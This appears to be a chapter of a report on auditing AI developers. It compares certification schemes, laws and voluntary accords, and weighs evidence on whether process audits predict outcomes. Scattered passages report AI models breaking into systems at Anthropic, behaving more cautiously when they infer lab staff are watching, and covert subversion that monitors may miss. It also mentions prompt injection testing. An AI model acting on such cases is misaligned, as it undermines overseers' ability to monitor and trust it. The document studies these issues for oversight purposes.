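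Company announcements describe some of the testing. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it obtained AIUC-1. It reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and testing at least quarterly. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of one of its products, including tests for invented facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

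If 100 of the 900 tests concerned prompt injection and the system passed all of them, the auditor could rule out an attack success rate above about 3% at 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection.

Quarterly testing limits how old a result can be, but if a supplier changes the model inside its agent the day after a test, customers could still use an untested combination for three months. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer comparing two certificates needs to know which version each agent met.

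For an auditor of a frontier developer, the certificate's main limit is that it covers an agent, which can be built on another company's model. Testing the agent does not show how that other company gathered its training data or who can copy the model's weights. The SOC 2 half of the offering would cover those matters only if the company that trained the model bought its own report and included them in the scope.

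### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for the companies that train the most capable models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much they have to take on trust. The right-hand column applies the levels to the two-person rule for access to weights and is only an illustration.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor of the two-person rule might do |
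|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access and heavy reliance on what the company provides; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Read the policy and a set of tickets that the company selected |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a view of the whole company | Export the storage system's history, choose the sample and interview the approvers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Establish independently that the history covers every copy of the weights |
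| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Show that the company has no hidden copy and has not forged the history |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments fall short of it, relying on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives outsiders more, it usually does so under an individual contract with confidential terms, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the public sees the result. Brundage and colleagues think frontier developers in general should begin at AAL-1, and the few with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

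Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor has to find things the company has chosen to hide, such as a training run on a cluster missing from its records. That would require a trustworthy account of all the company's computing and a way to prove what each machine did. Cryptographic proofs of training are still research proposals, and few auditors have the necessary mix of skills. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on such methods, and the leading companies to join early trials.

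An AAL describes how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, not how demanding the criteria were. In this proposal, auditors check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable law and industry best practice. If the company's policy is weak and the law is vague, an AAL-2 audit can still establish with considerable confidence that the company followed that policy.

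The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to the company and wait for a period before taking a job there. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse if any of those assumptions stopped being true. A new body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

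### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. These duties combine outcome tests with process controls, but Article 55 does not require an outside audit.

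The European Commission can check compliance itself by demanding documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns these short articles into criteria that an auditor could use. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies have to show this another way.

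The code touches most of the process controls. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to respect the instructions that websites give to data-collecting software, and not to get around paywalls. Its safety and security chapter, for models with systemic risk, requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Signatories also commit to monitoring their models after release. If someone steals the weights, the signatory has to send the authorities a first report within five days. (The Act's logging articles apply to high-risk systems, not to these models.)

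Every signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will manage these risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer, shows what one might contain, with sections on security measures, monitoring after release, independent external assessors and who in the company is responsible for what. Under the code, a signatory reviews at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. These two questions closely match design and operating effectiveness, but the company assesses itself and sends the result to the Commission's AI Office.

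Outside review under the code mostly means testing models, so an evaluator might never see an access log. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early, public search found nobody suitable.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as SmartLoan's credit scoring, to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Providers of credit-scoring systems may carry out this check themselves. Compact notes that the harmonised standard meant to define how to carry out the assessment was not yet available when the article appeared. The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 or later.

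### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, manages the risks of using its models internally, and uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards.

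The law requires the company to describe its use of outside assessors, though it could comply by saying very little. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them, but neither duty requires an independent audit.

SB 53 lets an auditor use a company's own published framework as audit criteria, because the company must follow that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. Suppose a framework promises two approvals for every grant of access to unreleased weights. The company chose that criterion, but once it is public, nine grants without two approvals could expose the company to legal action. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises only "appropriate access controls" runs much less risk,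 so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could entrench ineffective practices, while waiting could leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies powers to check what the companies report. Singer and colleagues consider some choices still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be. They also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to assess developers, without which its powers to check their reports have little force.

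California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended after its passage to follow SB 53 more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and does not require developers to commission an outside audit. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That department already examines banks, so its staff may be more familiar with control testing than most AI regulators.

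### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports.

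This arrangement is familiar from corporate audit and, unlike most of the schemes here, it asks for an outside judgement on whether the controls work. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor.

The companies agreed dates with the administration in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, under which, by 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for the controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors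 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor should then ask to see the draft standards and object to any that can't be tested, but should not help write them, because the auditor would later be judging their own work. Each company also sets its own minimum, so six clean reports could be based on six different standards. A board committee that meets in January will probably have no external findings to consider.

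The auditor's task is not entirely clear either. The September accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, which is a process audit and would probably need several months of records. The December statement describes an external auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors the models daily becomes part of the company's monitoring, so someone else will have to judge whether that monitoring works.

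The table compares the schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Scheme | Controls reached | Outcome tests required | Who judges | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Access and logging, within management's scope | No | Independent accountant | The company |
| ISO 27001 | Access and logging | No | Certification body | The company |
| ISO 42001 | Data collection, logging, some monitoring | None set by the standard | Certification body | The company |
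| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | As SOC 2, plus safeguards on agents | Yes, every quarter | Accountant and accredited AIUC-1 auditor | The company |
| AI Assurance Levels (proposed) | Potentially all four | Yes, alongside process checks | Independent specialist auditor | Usually the developer; the proposal seeks alternatives |
| EU code, safety and copyright chapters | Data collection, access, monitoring after release | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer pays its evaluators |
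| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly access to weights and incident response, as the developer's framework describes them | The developer describes and reports its own | State authorities | The developer pays any outside assessor |
| White House accord | Monitoring of models; the rest depends on each company's standards | Not specified | External auditor and board committee | The company |

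## Whether good process audits have predicted good outcomes

Six AI companies are due to have hired external auditors by 31 December 2026, and their customers will soon have to decide how much a clean report should reassure them. AI audits are too new and few to show whether developers that pass later have fewer accidents. But factories, listed companies and firms that hold personal data have bought certificates and control audits for decades, and researchers have compared those that passed with those that did not.

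### Selection and effect

Suppose half of 1,000 companies are careful and half are careless. Each year, 2% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones have a serious security incident. Then someone introduces a certificate that doesn't change how any company works. Most careful companies apply because they will pass easily, and a few careless ones apply too.

| | Careful | Careless | Incidents a year | Rate |
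|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 42 | 8.4% |

The certified companies have 57% fewer incidents, but the whole difference comes from selection, because careful firms seek certificates. Earning the certificate has not made firms more careful or prevented any incidents.

Certified suppliers are safer in this example, so a customer can rely on the certificate whether it made them safer or safer companies chose to get it. A legislator who wants to make it compulsory needs evidence that the certificate itself reduces incidents. If it doesn't, requiring it of all 1,000 companies would still leave 60 incidents a year, and customers would lose a way to tell the companies apart.

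### Quality certificates, inspections and insurance claims

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. They compared adopters of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

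Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Managers who plan to expand have a reason to get a certificate that large buyers ask for, so some of the growth may have been planned before certification rather than caused by it. The injury result is probably more relevant to AI. ISO 9001 auditors examine how a company controls quality, and workers' safety is a side issue. An audit aimed at one outcome may do little to improve another, even in a well-run company.

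Inspections that companies do not choose give better evidence of an effect. In a 2012 *Science* study summarized by the U.S. Department of Labor, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian firms that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 firms in the same industries and regions that inspectors had not visited in the previous two years. They used payroll and injury records from 1996 to 2006 and found that inspections cut injury rates by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

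Careful firms could not volunteer for these inspections, so selection is unlikely to explain the result. But the inspectors also walked around the workplace looking for hazards, and they could fine the employer. The study is therefore good evidence that uninvited inspections with penalties make workplaces safer, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a certificate that a company orders, scopes and pays for.

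Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic defences against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware protection. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. In the invented example above, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80%, even if every careful company had a certificate and no careless one did. A 92% gap means the uncertified group makes claims at more than 12 times the rate of the certified one. Selection could produce a gap that large if the groups also differ in size or business, so the figure's value as evidence depends on how well it was adjusted for such differences.

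Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can receive cyber insurance with the certificate, but some may forget they have it or suffer losses too small to be worth claiming.

There is separate evidence that the controls themselves work. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (2019), Such and colleagues judged whether the scheme's controls would stop attackers from exploiting 200 vulnerabilities over the internet in small companies' networks. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of them. This supports the scheme's design, but an auditor still has to check that a given company has installed the updates. The basic certificate is based on the company's own answers to a questionnaire. For the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's machines.

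### Internal-control audits of listed companies

The largest body of evidence on control audits comes from the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting, and requires the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on those controls. Researchers can compare those opinions with errors later found in the accounts.

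Bad findings about controls have been associated with worse outcomes. *Accruals Quality and Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) found that companies that had disclosed material weaknesses, the most serious kind of control deficiency, made accounting estimates that matched their later cash flows less well than other companies' estimates did. The association came mainly from company-wide weaknesses, rather than weaknesses in the handling of one type of account. Auditors can make up for a faulty stock count by counting the stock themselves, but they have no similar remedy when managers override the rules.

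Companies with weak controls might be in businesses where estimates are harder. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) therefore followed companies over time and found that estimates improved at those whose auditors confirmed that they had fixed their weaknesses. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, came closer to an experiment by comparing companies just above and below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold below which they could delay compliance. Compliance led managers to report earnings more conservatively, as Congress had intended, but its costs were high enough that on balance it lowered small companies' market value.

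Clean findings have been much less reliable. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority of these companies had reported any weakness while the errors were occurring, and that share fell over time.

The same audit can be informative when it finds a problem and nearly useless when it does not. As an invented example, suppose 5% of companies have a serious hidden error, and auditors report weak controls at 30% of those companies and at 5% of the others. An adverse report then raises the chance of an error from 5% to 24%, while a clean report lowers it only to 3.7%. Customers of AI developers will mostly see clean reports, because companies are more likely to publish those.

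### Facebook and Equifax

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accountancy firm PwC reviewed the programme for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned from press reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from Facebook users. A researcher's quiz app had collected the data, mostly in 2014, from people who installed it and from their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

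The assessments probably failed mainly because of their limited scope and lack of independent evidence, rather than because of sampling. Facebook had built its platform to let apps collect data about users' friends who had never installed the apps, so each control could pass a test of whether it ran as written while the data left the company. Gray (2018) explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that such assessments could rest heavily on management's own assertions.

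When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for assessing the company's privacy program. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

The credit bureau Equifax had written policies but still ran unpatched software, and an audit did find the problem. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the company's own auditors had examined its handling of software updates in 2015 and found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed. Equifax never repeated the audit, and several of the problems remained two years after it.

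In March 2017, Equifax's security staff told colleagues to fix a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a common tool for building websites, within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files, and a scan also missed it. Intruders entered in May and stayed until late July, taking data on about 147 million people. The 2015 auditors had been neither dishonest nor careless, but Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems to show what a check had left out, and no rule requiring someone to go back and confirm the repairs.

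Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. She described anti-discrimination policies and grievance offices as "symbolic structures". Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when an organisation sets up structures that mainly display obedience, whether or not it changes how it treats people. Edelman found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence that employers had obeyed the law. An auditor makes the same mistake by accepting a safety committee's charter as evidence of safety.

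### The Delve allegations

The most serious recent allegations concern whether auditors did any testing. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In *Delve* (March 2026), DeepDelver, an anonymous former client writing with others, accused the company of generating auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence.

DeepDelver analysed 494 draft SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 drafts covering a period of operation had identical tests and results. Some drafts contained the auditor's favourable conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its company.

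Some of the shared results were statements of fact. For example, all 259 drafts stated that the auditor could not test whether departing customers' data was deleted, because no customer had left. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customer during its three-month period, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be about one in 590,000. Another row paired a control that required cyber insurance with a result about security incidents.

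In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies producing fake reports or evidence. It argues that companies following the same framework will have similar reports, that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to correct, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and alone issue the final reports. Standard templates could well explain identical lists of controls, but not why 259 companies would all have kept every customer, unless somebody corrected the drafts later. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the published reports and found that only the signature differed. The auditors' working papers could settle the dispute, because they should show which records each auditor inspected and when.

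Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Delve said it would stay in business and offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests from April, according to Infinity Compliance. If the allegations are true, the audits were neither honest nor independent, and better sampling would not have helped.

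Under the AICPA's peer review system, accounting firms inspect one another's work. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first inspection. Lema, which sells software for managing supplier risk, also quotes an AICPA notice about allegations against a compliance vendor. The AICPA promised action against any members found to have broken professional standards, worked without a licence or failed to enrol for inspection. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has since advised inspectors on the risks of SOC 2 work, which firms now do more of.

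### Audits of outcomes have failed too

Audits that test results can have the same problems. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor measures an outcome called the impact ratio, which is 0.75 for women if a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the employer decides whether its tool influences hiring enough to need an audit.

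In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs, and an outsider could not tell which. The published ratios are a poor guide to the typical employer because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and those with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that it doesn't.

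Enforcement did little to correct this. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Outcome audits that companies commission voluntarily have been criticized over their independence and publication. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, describes two audits of hiring software. Researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Critics objected that pymetrics had paid for this "third-party" audit and that its employees had co-written the published paper. A consultancy audited HireVue, a competitor, by reading documents and interviewing people. HireVue was criticized for misrepresenting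 the results and for releasing the report only to readers who agreed to keep it confidential. Readers had similar reasons to distrust the pymetrics audit, which tested outcomes, and the HireVue audit, which mostly examined process.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) cites Solarova and colleagues' and Holznagel's critiques of the early audits, and concludes from them that a formal report can still be weak if nobody has specified the criteria, the relevant evidence or the tests for systemic risk. For example, an auditor checking the duty to reduce risks to children could confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment and introduced a new setting, without measuring whether children saw less harmful material afterwards.

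Yoo's experiment shows that irrelevant evidence can be hard to spot in a finished report. A small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In one version of the test, Yoo secretly gave it technical evidence that belonged to a different passage. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports as largely correct but found that they seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model could reach the right answer by reading the passage, then cite unrelated evidence for it. The experiment used one small model, so the rate may not apply to better models or to people, but a reader who checks only whether a conclusion sounds right would miss misused evidence in any author's work.

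### What the informative audits had in common

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. Factories in the state had to commission pollution audits, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy.

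Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The rules applied to randomly chosen factories, so selection cannot explain the difference. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. It is still the best evidence that honest auditing depends on how auditors are hired, paid and checked, and that honest audits can change what companies do.

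For AI, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They would let a developer correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers. That freedom would have helped at Facebook, where the important question was whether the permitted flow of data was acceptable.

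Who supplies the list of what to audit matters as much as who pays the auditor. Equifax could not check systems missing from its inventory, and New York employers could leave themselves off the list of those needing an audit. Similarly, an access audit that starts from approval tickets can miss access that was granted without one.

Readers can also check how often an auditor finds exceptions. One report without exceptions is unremarkable, but 259 in a row from the same firm deserve a closer look. If careful auditors of similar companies find at least one exception in 20% of audits, the chance of 259 clean audits in a row is far below one in a trillion. Auditors could publish the share of their audits that found exceptions, across all clients, without revealing any client's weaknesses. They could also publish the share of problems that clients had fixed by the next audit, which is the number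 Equifax's directors needed in 2016.

### Carrying the evidence over to AI developers

The findings about incentives should apply fairly well to AI audits, because they concern people who want to keep a client or close a sale. The effects would probably differ in size, because safety inspectors in California were looking for hazards, such as unguarded machines, that they knew caused injuries and that employers knew how to fix. Nobody has comparable evidence that reviewing an AI developer's logs prevents a given share of harm.

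The certificates that AI companies already hold also do not help tell the companies apart. Gomez and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic display SOC 2 and ISO certifications, and they found little evidence that outside assurance covers whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic held its certificates in 2025 while the filters on its contractor platforms were off. That was a failure of audit scope and does not suggest that the auditors were dishonest.

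There are too few leading AI developers for a study like Levine and Toffel's. Suppose one unaudited developer in ten has a catastrophic security failure each year, and good audits halve that rate. Over five years, six unaudited developers would have three failures between them on average, and six audited ones would have 1.5. The audited group would have a 21% chance of no failures, compared with 4% for the unaudited group. Researchers could not reliably tell the groups apart, and there are hardly twelve leading developers to compare.

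Counting smaller incidents would give more data, but better logs and stricter auditors reveal more incidents, so audited companies may well look worse at first. Researchers therefore need an outcome that does not depend on what the developer notices.

A company could run an experiment to test whether audits improve outcomes. A developer with 40 internal platforms could audit 20 of them in January, chosen at random, and the rest in July. In June, an outside team could plant the same faults on all 40, such as an expired account that still works or a filter that is switched off, and count how many the staff find and fix within a week. Because the order was random, a large difference between the two groups would reflect the audits and not the care of teams that volunteered.

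## What auditors, evaluators and developers say process evidence is worth

Until someone runs such an experiment, much of the evidence on what process audits are worth has to come from the people who conduct, undergo or pay for them, most of whom have something to gain from the answer. Researchers have interviewed a few small groups of auditors and staff, and in 2026 evaluators, developers and their critics argued publicly about how outsiders should do this work.

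### Audits based on interviews and documents

The most detailed account of a process audit of AI is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022), which is based on 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca and interviews with 18 people. In the last quarter of 2021, an outside professional services firm examined how far AstraZeneca's staff followed the company's own principles for ethical data and AI. The auditors interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents for the company as a whole and for selected projects. They did not inspect code, datasets or model outputs. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

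One participant complained that the auditors discussed only basic assumptions and whether the paperwork was complete: "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi answer that this kind of audit needs less access to trade secrets than a review of the code, and that it can improve systems the company has not built yet. They conclude that it can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but that it cannot verify claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time without technical tests.

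Even the narrower claim was hard to check. AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects to examine closely. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods. A team could avoid the audit by describing its work that way. Training data was also hard to check when a system came from an outside partner. When the auditors discussed one such system, the participant who had questioned the audit's relevance had already tried and failed to see the data, and told them to ask the partner that held it.

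Because an audit was coming, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business units set up procedures so that they could show they were following them. Similarly, Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in by its models only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR. In both cases the benefit came from preparing for outsiders, before they had reached any conclusion. But Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and he and Floridi acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good results.

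Some clients may not want a test of the model. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed three AI auditors at a Big Four accountancy firm in the Netherlands, each of whom had worked on about three AI audits. They said clients mainly wanted to manage their reputation and reassure stakeholders. Public bodies hoped to prevent questions about their algorithms, and improving the system was a lesser benefit.

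These three auditors agreed on themes with the client, collected questions from published frameworks, and asked the client for evidence on each question. Two of them found it hard to tell which questions were relevant. A client that helps choose the themes and then supplies the evidence has a lot of influence over the result, so the auditor needs some evidence from other sources. All three thought AI audits contribute to trustworthy AI, but Sewandono, who was an intern at the firm, points out that they were judging their own profession.

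In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote an interview script and a scoring grid to examine process and outcomes together. They tried them on two systems: a company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who had built, managed or used the tools. An accuracy test would not have revealed that the company had built its tool largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for".

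Kim and colleagues collected no outcome evidence in either trial, such as performance results or the data behind the model. They list this as a limitation and note that outsiders often struggle to get such material. Staff turnover also weakened their interviews. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee found it confusing to answer questions about work done long before. The researchers were testing their own design, and the accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped pay for the study.

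### Whether process evidence can stand alone

None of these researchers claims that process evidence alone can show that a model is safe. The most useful test of this question so far is METR's review of Anthropic's own case for its safety, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It considers whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

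Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent harm. Evaluators can investigate the first claim by testing the models. The second depends on process controls such as monitoring of internal use, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. METR's agreement rested mostly on the first claim, but that support weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will need better evidence for the second.

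Anthropic's internal report also contained examples that the company left out of the public version. There can be good reason to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses would help someone evade it. But Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, also sees limits in documents. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors to confirm their work, test their claims by different methods, or supply expertise they lack. A review of documents can expose bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the documents describe the intended design, and safeguards may work differently in operation. The forum adds that outside assessments complement internal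 safety work and do not replace it. This position benefits its members because it lets them decide when an outsider is needed.

Auditors who prefer technical tests also have doubts about relying on one kind of evidence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American, September 2026) describes research by the non-profit lab Transluce on how models respond to different people. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that they were talking to employees of an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that of newer models does not.

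Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone". He wants auditors to sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being watched, which requires good records of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling past conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, because a log can correct a misleading test result but does not cover situations that have not yet arisen.

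An agreement from November 2026 shows how evaluators might combine the two. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes four claims about subversion that the evaluator Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. Subversion means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what each claim requires.

| Claim | Main evidence needed |
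|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Process: training data and records of changes to training |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out | Outcome: tests of the models |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Process: logs and monitoring flags, with a check on coverage |
| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Outcome: tests of the monitors on known cases |

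A test of a finished model would say little about the first or third claim, and records alone would not settle the other two.

### How much access is enough

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This is much more access than the Frontier Model Forum supported a year earlier, when it said assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, while the developer protects its weights and training data.

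Chiodo considers Amodei's proposal naive. He says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. AstraZeneca's experience partly supports him. One auditor there said the richest information came from listening to answers and asking follow-up questions, which is impossible with a folder of files. But auditors still need a record or a test to confirm anything important they hear in an interview.

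Kim and colleagues asked six experts about their framework: three from financial services, two lawyers from the car industry and one from a non-profit. One said they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better. Frontier developers have been more willing, though on terms they negotiated themselves. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered their internal use of AI agents.

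On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities only within that run and the agreed access.

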